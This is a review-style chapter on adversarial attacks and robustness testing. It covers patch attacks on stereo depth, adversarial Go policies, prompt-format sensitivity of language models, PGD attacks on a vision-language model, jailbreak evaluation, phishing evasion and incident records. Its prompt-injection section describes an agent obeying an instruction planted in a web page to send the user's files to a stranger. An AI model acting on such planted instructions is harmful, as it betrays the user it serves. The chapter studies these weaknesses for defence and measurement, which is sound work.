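*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also identifies repeated blocks as one of three useful properties, along with dense gaps and sharp edges. In its physical test, a ground vehicle with cameras 0.3 metres apart approached each patch to within 2 metres and took about 144 pairs of pictures. The vehicle had no separate depth sensor, so the researchers measured errors against a distance that they had also estimated from pictures.

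An attacker could also cover an entire vehicle with a texture. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) optimised one through 3D rendering so that the vehicle's estimated depth blended into the background. When run on the results, a complete set of driving software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

Existing defences failed against the projected patterns. The Florida team proposes using the similarity scores of the competing matches to recognise an ambiguous pattern and suppress the false depth. According to the University of Florida, the team also modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns, rather than only training them on more examples.

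### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go can be used to test a complete working system, with clear rules and a clear winner. KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go far better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

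The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves, but it didn't use the network's gradients. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo set to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before every move.

The adversary wins without playing well by ordinary standards. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In Go, a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo treats the ring as safe and does not defend it until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of Wang's coauthors, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help.

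Like PGD, training the adversary is a worst-case search, and its win rate is a lower bound on what the best possible opponent could achieve. But there is no original input for the adversary to stay close to. It chooses every one of its moves freely within the rules, and by the middle of the game the board may look unlike anything KataGo met in training. The maximum is over strategies,

max over strategies π of the probability that π beats KataGo,

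so the rules of Go take the place of the perturbation budget. Under the usual definition, the losing positions aren't adversarial examples at all, since nobody has altered them from something else. They expose a related weakness, in that excellent average performance hides inputs on which the program fails badly and an opponent can reach those inputs on purpose.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training a new adversary against each:

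- The version of KataGo trained on positions from the attack lost 91% of games to its new adversary.
- In the second defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for several rounds. The result resisted the adversaries it had met, but a new one won 81% of games.
- The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was to blame. The new program lost 78% of games.

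Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of it but not the general rule that would have kept them safe. Networks trained on FGSM examples had failed against PGD in much the same way. Go should be easier to defend than road vision, because the program already plays against an opponent in training and the rules limit what an attacker can do. A robust Go program may still be possible despite these three failed defences, and training against a much wider variety of attacks might work better.

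### An image-quality model for CT scans

In some applications, adversarial examples are useful for measuring sensitivity even if nobody is likely to attack the model. Hospitals want the lowest dose of radiation that still gives a usable CT scan, and they can test this on a phantom, a plastic object with known inserts. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) studied a network that replaces human raters in this test. It predicts how certain a person would be that an insert is present, on a scale from 0 to 3, and marks where the insert is.

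The attacks used full access to the network. FGSM changed the score in up to 75% of images without a visible difference. The slower Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful ℓ2 change, succeeded on 52% of images for the score and 55% for the location. Its success rate fell to 7% after adversarial training on the score and to 13% after adversarial training on both tasks. The network's agreement with human raters on clean images did not measurably change.

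The 7% probably overstates the improvement. Even before the training, the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded less often than single-step FGSM. By Athalye and colleagues' checks, this suggests that the Carlini–Wagner attack was missing adversarial examples. At a perturbation size of 0.1, which Balli and colleagues count as imperceptible, FGSM still succeeded about 60% of the time against the network trained on the score. The training stopped FGSM almost completely at sizes below 0.01, so the benefit of training depends on the perturbation size.

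The success rate is also an incomplete measure of harm, because a change from 2 to 3 counts as much as one from 0 to 3. The scans came from a commercial scanner, but the attacks changed stored images and the target was a research model. No one measured whether the errors would change the dose a hospital chose, and the experiment involved no patients.

### A fast substitute for a reactor simulation

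Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, apply adversarial testing to engineering simulation, where sensitivity analysis has long been routine. They attacked surrogates, which are neural networks that reproduce the results of a slow simulation in milliseconds. The surrogates model a heat exchanger of a kind considered for advanced reactors. Each one takes the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flowing through the wall at 100 points, for a total of 102 inputs. It predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 locations, with an error of about 1.5% on ordinary test cases.

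The attacker changes a few of the 102 numbers, using a trial-and-error search that needs only the model's outputs. In the table, an attack counts as successful if the error exceeds 30% of the size of the whole predicted field.

| Surrogate | Effective number of sensitive inputs | 1 input changed | 3 inputs changed | 10 inputs changed | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
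| NOMAD | 31.3 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 62.8% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 37.0% |

Random changes of the same kind rarely did this much damage. When three inputs were altered, random changes succeeded against S-DeepONet 1.0% of the time, compared with 94.5% for changes found by the search.

The second column summarises a local sensitivity analysis. Let sᵢ be the size of the change in the whole output per unit change in input i. The effective number of sensitive inputs is

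(s₁ + … + s₁₀₂)² / (s₁² + … + s₁₀₂²).

The measure of how concentrated a model's sensitivity is equals 1 if a single input has all the influence and 102 if all inputs have equal influence. When the attacker can change only one input, the two models with the most concentrated sensitivity are the easiest to attack, as expected. When the attacker can change three or more, S-DeepONet does worst by far. POD-DeepONet hardly gets worse, because its other inputs have little effect and it can only produce combinations of 32 fixed patterns, which limits the possible error.

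Roy and colleagues' abstract combines changes to fewer than 1% of inputs with errors of 37–63%, but these figures come from different results. Fewer than 1% means one of the 102 inputs, and no attack on a single input pushed any model's error above 40%. They also stress that every successful single-input attack passed a check for statistical outliers. This was almost guaranteed, because the permitted inlet speeds and temperatures extend only about one standard deviation either side of the average.

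It is also unclear how much of the error comes from the surrogate. In attacks on MIMONet and NOMAD, the inlet speed typically rose from about 4.5 to 4.8 metres per second. If a false sensor reading caused this, the true flow in the exchanger would be unchanged, so even an exact simulation given that reading would be wrong. But a 7% rise in speed should change the velocities by roughly 7% and the pressure differences by perhaps 14%, so an error above 30% suggests that the surrogate greatly exaggerates the effect. Running the original simulation on the altered inputs would show by how much.

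All of these results are for the models alone. Roy and colleagues assume an attacker who can already alter sensor readings before they reach the surrogate, and say they haven't demonstrated an attack on a complete plant system.

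## Tests on language and multimodal models

The reactor surrogates take numbers as inputs, so a tester can change each input by a measured amount. A large language model takes text, called a prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Text has no exact equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. Most tests have therefore used changes that an ordinary user might make without thinking, rather than searching for the most damaging change.

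### Small changes to text

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, so a white-box attacker can still compute a gradient. Following the gradient usually leads to a point that matches no token, so the attacker has to pick a real one instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token question has about a million variants that differ in one token and about 475 billion that differ in two. Swapping a token also changes the numbers a lot, so a linear approximation may predict the effect badly. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes optimisation over text as close to random search, and reports that people working by hand still find more effective attacks than automated methods do.

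The number of changed words isn't a sensible budget either. Deleting "not" from "Which of these animals is not a mammal?" changes the right answer, while rewording the entire question can leave it the same. Testers therefore either use only changes that preserve the right answer by construction or ask someone to check that it hasn't changed.

### Formatting and scoring

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules for building prompt formats from interchangeable parts. In a prompt with the labels "Passage:" and "Answer:", the rules can change the separator after each label, the capitalization and the gap between the passage and the answer, but not the words. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and measured the spread in accuracy (highest minus lowest).

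The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across the models and settings, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. GPT-3.5, tested with a larger set of formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under another format.

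Sclar and colleagues note that testing ten formats gives only a lower bound on the true spread. The spread also understates how far an attacker could lower accuracy, because it is measured with the same format for every question. Suppose two formats each give 70% accuracy, but the errors fall on different questions. The spread is zero, yet an attacker who chose the worse format for each question would reduce accuracy to 40%.

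Later models also showed large effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points.

Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers, without letting it write a reply. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared rigid methods like this with having a second language model judge whether each reply matches the correct answer. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 varied from 25% to 90% under the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17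 points, but twelve scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so 1.7 was probably meant.) The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with an average correlation between templates of 0.92 instead of 0.30.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence supports this well for average accuracy but less well for individual answers. To check the automated judge, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 prompt templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the share with mixed results was 48%.

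A model's average accuracy can stay the same even when many of its answers change, because changes from right to wrong can cancel out changes from wrong to right. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) states that when the options in multiple-choice questions are reordered, the accuracies under any two of the tested orders can differ by at most the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order. The flip rate can still be high when the accuracies are equal.

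Formatting has smaller effects on most recent models, with some large exceptions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared layouts for long lists of instructions. For prompts with 40 or 80 instructions, prose and tables scored within about 2.5 points of plain text for every model except Gemini Flash, which lost up to 18 points. Many of Gemini Flash's replies in these cases contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time on a legal classification task when the prompt included worked examples, but 45.5% of the time with a simpler prompt. "Yes" was the correct answer about half the time. An average over models would hide both failures, but a company using one of these models with the wrong prompt would encounter them often.

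### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested a wider range of changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They introduced typos and spacing errors, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, added irrelevant context such as a persona, and paraphrased the questions. To check that the right answers hadn't changed, they had a language model judge samples of every type of change, and three expert annotators labelled samples of the riskiest ones. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the changed prompt kept all the crucial information.

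The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost under the worst change in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
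| Llama 3.1-8b | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models were much steadier than the Llama models under padding, but not under typos. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about three points less to typos than the smallest Llama did. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning. However, writing out its reasoning before answering made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall but reduced its average loss from the most damaging word-level changes only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that a language model's wording may be easier for other models to process than a person's.

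These tests measure sensitivity to careless input. The typos are like random noise on an image, and typos chosen to be as harmful as possible would presumably do more damage. Even so, a single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in each model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

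Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question,

where the second part comes from asking the same question in different ways. Their brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. Suppose a model always gets a quarter of the questions right, always gets another quarter wrong, and is right on the remaining half under half of the wordings. The total variance is 0.25, each part contributes 0.125, and the score is 50%.

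This is a form of global sensitivity analysis. The score combines the effect of wording alone with the effect of its interaction with the question, a sum that sensitivity analysts call a total Sobol index. In the earlier example of x₁ + 3x₁x₂, the total index for x₂ is 75%, all of it from the interaction.

Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares don't show how often a model fails. A model that answered every question correctly under 98% of the wordings would still have a brittleness score of 100%, because no question would be consistently harder than another. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so the score includes any variation between runs of the same prompt.

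### The order of options and evidence

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question is a cleaner test, because it rarely affects which option is right. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects with four options per question. They measured accuracy with the correct option in position A for every question, then repeated this for B, C and D. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies, in percentage points.

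| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Average of four prompting methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

The fourth method combined examples with reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step reasoning both reduce the bias. Reasoning clearly helped most models, but the benefit of size is hard to see beyond Qwen3-32B, whose average gap was slightly smaller than those of two far larger models. The bias also depends on language. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 2.2 points.

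Li and colleagues describe models trained to reason at length before answering as nearly immune, based mainly on DeepSeek-V3.2, which was much steadier in that mode. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reaches a similar conclusion from an American law school entrance test. On 1,037 past questions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% under three very different prompts, and shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference to any of the eight reasoning models tested.

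Scores this high leave little room for instability. If one prompt gives a 1.2% error rate and another gives 1.4%, at most 2.6% of the answers can have changed between right and wrong. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. The entrance test therefore shows that the best models are stable on questions that are easy for them.

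Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, measured how often individual answers changed instead of average accuracy. They tested 18 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, and asked each question with the options, text passages, documents or images in up to six different orders. A question counted as a flip if any of the answers differed. Gemini-Pro 3.1 had the lowest average flip rate, at 13.4%. The rates were 17% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% for ChatGPT 5.5, the steadiest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, had a rate of 62%. When only the order of the options changed, the rates were 11% for Gemini-Pro 3.1, 13% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 9% for ChatGPT 5.5.

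These three models reasoned before answering, but that didn't stop order from affecting their individual answers. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' finding, because a model can change its answer often without favouring any one position. Some flips would also occur if the tester repeated the same prompt. Paruchuri and colleagues found that reordering caused substantially more flips than repetition in two Gemini models, but they didn't separate the two effects for Claude or ChatGPT.

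Even a test that only changes the order of the inputs needs checking, because the new order can change the right answer. For example, swapping two images can change the answer to a question about "the second image", and a model that kept its original answer would then be wrong. Paruchuri and colleagues had to exclude 52 of the 70 questions in one image dataset because the questions mentioned an image's position.

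The average accuracy of the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 seems less sensitive to format and order than that of 2023 models, although the studies use different tasks and scoring methods. The remaining sensitivity is considerable for anyone who relies on a single answer, since around one multiple-choice answer in ten from the best multimodal models can depend on the order of the options.

### Images make the input continuous again

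A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers like those that represent text tokens, and the language model processes both together. An attacker can compute how the model's output depends on each pixel and adjust the pixels slightly, so perturbation budgets and projected gradient descent (PGD) work as they do for image classifiers.

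NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* tests PaliGemma 2, a small open model, with a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" The model answers "stop" when shown the original picture. The attack changes only the picture, using PGD to raise the model's raw score for "go" relative to its score for "stop".

| PGD step | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" |
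|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

The model's answer changes between the fourth and eighth steps. By the end, the score for "go" is 8.1 higher than the score for "stop", which makes "go" about 3,400 times as probable, because probabilities depend exponentially on the scores. The attacker isn't limited to these two answers, because the language model is in effect a classifier with as many classes as it has tokens. The same method produced "eject", a reply that the designer of a driving system might never have planned for.

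The demonstration is white-box and covers one picture, one model and one known prompt, so it provides no success rate. NVIDIA also optimised a patch that covered only part of the picture. This patch depended heavily on exact placement and lighting, so NVIDIA expects such patches to fail as real stickers unless the attacker simulates many views during the optimisation, as in the stop-sign experiments.

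The attack on PaliGemma 2 doesn't show that the altered picture would fool a commercial model with hidden parameters. It might, because adversarial examples often transfer between image classifiers. But those classifiers usually shared a task and a fixed list of labels, whereas commercial vision-language models may differ in their encoders, prompts and possible answers. A transfer rate measured on classifiers therefore can't replace a test on the commercial model.

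### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model will read, and the model follows them. The usual targets are agents, which are models connected to tools such as email or a web browser. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page where an attacker has written an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger.

An agent that obeys an instruction injected into a page has read the page correctly, but it wrongly treats the instruction as though the user had written it. An adversarial example leaves the meaning of the input unchanged, so the right output stays the same, whereas an injected instruction adds meaning that a good summary might even mention. A model could therefore give the same answer under every typo and reordering in the earlier tests and still follow the injected instruction. Making it less sensitive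 to surface changes wouldn't teach it whose instructions to follow.

An attacker can exploit both a model's sensitivity and its confusion of data with instructions by using optimisation to make a prompt injection more effective. The road signs with written commands in *CHAI* were closer to prompt injection than to the stickers on stop signs, because they worked through the meaning of the words.

Success is often easier to define for a prompt injection than for other attacks on language models, because testers can check whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending an unauthorised email. But Rando and colleagues explain why the resulting success rates are hard to compare. A realistic test needs working tools and multi-step tasks, which are expensive to build, so many researchers simulate the environment and have another language model judge whether the attack succeeded. Developers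 also update commercial models and add filters, sometimes without announcing it, so a rate measured one month may not apply the next.

An attack's measured success rate depends on the number of attempts as much as on the environment. If an injection works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so either figure could be reported for the same agent. The rate also depends on whether the attacker is allowed to adapt to the safeguards, since adaptive attackers have defeated many published safeguards.

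### Whether these problems are harder than image classification

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks against language models is making even less measurable progress than research on images did. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, helped write earlier papers on broken image defences and on the limits of perturbation budgets. The group points out that after a decade, even the artificial problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved. The newer problems with language models lack several features that made the pixel problem manageable.

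Failure is harder to define for jailbreaks than for image classification. An image classifier fails when it gives the wrong label. In a jailbreak, an attacker gets a language model to produce harmful content that its safeguards should block, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Even people can find it hard to tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

The attacks also have no natural limit. An image attack has to leave the picture recognisable, which a limit on the norm of the perturbation roughly ensures. But a model is supposed to withhold harmful content whatever the input, so any prompt can count as an attack. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for a classifier, because anyone could retrain one to be wrong.

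Evaluation depends on judges that make mistakes. Language models used as judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judges. A defence whose filter resembles the judge may get a nearly perfect score while missing the same cases as the judge. A defence can also look safe by refusing every request, so testers have to measure usefulness too, but no single test set does this for a general-purpose model.

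Rando and colleagues also set out the replies. The most persuasive is that researchers have moved to the real problem from a convenient simplification, which assumed small perturbations that real attackers never had to respect. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but they see hardly any progress against the worst attacks, as opposed to average ones.

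The first reply is right about relevance, and the evidence from stop signs and Go also shows that useful attacks need not stay within a norm bound. But the reply doesn't solve the problem of measurement. When the attack success rate falls, the model may be safer or the testers may have searched badly, and it is difficult to tell which without an agreed set of attacks.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they are demonstrating a practical danger or trying to understand a weakness, and that those trying to understand a weakness choose narrow, well-defined problems. The order of answer options is one such problem. Four options can appear in only 24 orders, so a tester can try them all and find the exact worst case for a question, as long as the model's answers don't vary at random. For images, establishing the worst case would require a certificate. The answer-order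 test would cover only one harmless kind of change, and would not show whether an agent obeys a planted instruction.

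## Incident records, practitioner surveys and rules

Most of the failures described so far happened in researchers' experiments. If adversarial examples mattered as much in deployed machine learning as they do in research, criminals would use them, companies would defend against them, and regulators would specify how to test for them. There is some evidence on each point, though much less than from experiments.

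### How phishing pages get past detectors

Phishing websites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, are a good place to look for real attacks because criminals profit from fooling the detectors and security companies keep copies of the pages. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined pages from a commercial detector that uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades, such as restyling a company's name or stretching its logo. They saw no evidence that anyone had computed a perturbation from a gradient.

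A logo stretched to fool a phishing detector counts as an adversarial example in the broad sense, because the page is still a phishing page and the model misclassifies it. So criminals appear to exploit the sensitivity of deployed models. They seem to rely on experience and guesswork, like the spammers who padded their emails with innocent words.

In a larger, more detailed study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran research detectors on 451,000 phishing pages from 2021 to 2023, then sorted 1,000 missed pages per detector by hand. The table covers the four detectors that match logos.

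| Detector | Missed pages with a visible change | Most common visible change | Missed pages with a logo much like the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 55.5% | Outdated logo (15.4%) | 44.5% |
| Phishpedia | 73.6% | Outdated logo (19.4%) | 26.4% |
| PhishZoo | 35.1% | Text added to the image (7.9%) | 64.9% |
| Involution | 76.0% | Text added to the image (15.3%) | 24.0% |

Simple visible changes therefore account for 2,402 of the 4,000 misses, or 60%. Some of these changes may not be deliberate evasion, since a phisher might use an outdated logo only because he copied an old page. Ordinary maintenance also improved detection. When Ji and colleagues added about 100 logo images to a reference list of some 3,000, Phishpedia's detection rate on brands it knew rose from 74% to 88%.

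The other 40% are harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues suggest that the close imitations could indicate deliberate manipulation, partly because most of their similarity scores fell just below the detectors' thresholds. But any logo that a detector fails to recognise must score below its threshold, and many of Phishpedia's misses could have scored anywhere between 0.6 and its threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues had also retrained the detectors, so no phisher could have tuned a page to those exact copies. An attack on another detector might have transferred to these, but we can't tell from the scores whether one did.

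### Incident databases

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient computations.

Another catalogue, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), describes techniques for attacking AI systems and rates each one as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Realized means that real attackers have used the technique. "Evade AI Model" is rated Realized, but the entry covers deepfakes that fool biometric logins as well as altered inputs, so the rating doesn't establish that a criminal has used a small perturbation. Developing one's own adversarial attack is rated only Demonstrated. Obtaining existing attack software is rated Realized, but that entry includes tools that weren't designed for adversarial attacks.

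The number of case studies in ATLAS is also a poor measure of crime. Trend Micro, a security company, counted 31 in 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 in 2026 and calls them "incident analyses", but many are exercises by researchers. Of the six numbered 23 to 28, five describe what researchers did or could have done. The other, about computing clusters left open to the internet, reports traces of real criminals mining cryptocurrency. None of the six involves a small change to a classifier's input, though MITRE links one to "Evade AI Model" because an attacker who tampered with the model itself might cause it to misclassify.

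Other case studies in the catalogue do involve a search for inputs that a deployed model gets wrong. In one, a red team (security staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tested a Microsoft Azure service. The team optimised adversarial examples offline with full access to the model, then replayed them against the live system. In another, researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter from the scores it left in message headers, and used the copy to get past the real filter. These cases show that such attacks can work on products, but the attackers were security testers and researchers, not criminals.

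### Attacks that leave no record

A successful adversarial example is unlikely to appear in any of these records, because the model gives a confident wrong answer and nobody has a reason to look again. The phishing data, for example, seem to come from the commercial detector that Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*. The detector calculates its confidence that a page imitates a known brand. It flags high-confidence pages as phishing, treats low-confidence pages as benign, and sends only the pages in between to a security analyst. An attacker who optimised a page well would push the confidence into the low range, where no analyst would see the page, so the 9,000 uncertain pages leave out the most successful evasions.

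Incident records can greatly understate the share of attacks that are hard to notice. Suppose 1,000 simple attacks and 100 optimised ones get past a detector, and analysts later notice half of the simple attacks but only 1% of the optimised ones. The record then contains 500 simple attacks and one optimised attack. Optimised attacks make up about 9% of those that got past the detector but only 0.2% of those recorded.

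Sample size adds to the uncertainty. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* comes with screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Even if those pages were a random sample, and an analyst could always recognise a computed perturbation, finding none in 100 would still be compatible with up to about 3% of all evasive pages having one. In practice, an analyst can't tell from a picture of an altered logo how its designer arrived at it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this, calling the absence of gradients a *probatio diabolica*, the legal term for something almost impossible to prove, and they recommend research on the forensics of adversarial examples.

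The title of their paper is also narrower than it may sound, because an attacker can optimise a perturbation without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best one and repeats. The gradient-based attack in the same paper does the same search, but uses the gradient to choose which changes to try.

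Later papers sometimes repeat the finding without adding evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detectors, states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but its source is the paper by Apruzzese's group. It also gives reasons to expect such attacks to be rare in its field. Outsiders can't see a detector's gradients or freely query it, and the features of network traffic constrain one another. For example, an attacker who adds packets to a connection also changes its total size and probably its duration.

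### Why simple tricks are usually enough

Optimised attacks are probably uncommon, because a criminal has no reason to put extra effort into an optimised perturbation when a stretched logo works. This is a better reason to think they are uncommon than the lack of records.

Deployed systems also make searching difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not learn which message triggered it or even that a model was involved. Lowd and Meek's black-box attacks on spam filters took a median of more than 100,000 queries, and a system like this would probably block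 them long before that.

An attack takes time and preparation as well as queries. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution. The third-placed team submitted first, with 608 queries, and an attacker short of time might prefer its method. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on an attack algorithm. One practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues says that building a tool that can produce varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern takes more resources than optimisation.

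A phisher who fools the detector still has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of real phishing pages that had got past the commercial detector, most of them poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as phishing. A page that the detector misses therefore doesn't always lead to a theft. The study calls all these pages "adversarial" because they evaded the detector, so the word in its title is not evidence that anyone had optimised them.

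The economic argument depends on the defences criminals currently face. If companies made their detectors resistant to stretched logos and added text, optimised attacks would become more attractive.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can reveal unpublished attacks, but only those that companies noticed. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Comissoneru, Swann and Xia (2020) interviewed 28 organisations. Most had not worked out how to deal with the subject and lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems, detect attacks or respond to them. Comissoneru, Swann and Xia consider this a serious gap, and note that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced some form of adversarial attack in the preceding three years. The interviews show that most of these organisations were unprepared, but some may have lacked the tools because they had never needed them.

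In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced, their concerns and their defences. Nothing they measured predicted which organisations had been exposed to threats, but organisations' use of defences did depend on whether they had been exposed and how likely they thought they were to become a target. This is consistent with companies responding to experience, though companies with more defences may also notice more attacks. Respondents worried about unreliable decisions, leaks of business information and bias that an attacker might introduce into a model. Only the first resembles the usual harm from an adversarial example, so general concern about "machine learning attacks" can't be taken as concern about small perturbations.

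A survey of this size can miss rare attacks. If 1% of practitioners had experienced an attack with adversarial examples, there would be a 25% chance that none of 139 randomly chosen respondents had.

Prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how Grosse and colleagues' respondents saw the threat. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) found no correlation between a background in machine learning itself and concern about its security. The study was small, so this is weak evidence that background makes no difference. The two results are compatible, because someone can know how to train a model without knowing how people attack one. Opinions in the 2026 study also didn't always come from experience. Four participants said that generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, had security weaknesses, but only one participant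 had worked with them.

In another survey, Grosse's group asked practitioners whether they secured their models, and one reply was "Why do so?" Apruzzese and colleagues recall that when the group presented the results at a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". The surveys all show that companies have given adversarial examples a low priority, but they can't show whether the companies are right to do so.

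### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which mentions adversarial examples by name, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. After a delay agreed in 2026, it will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

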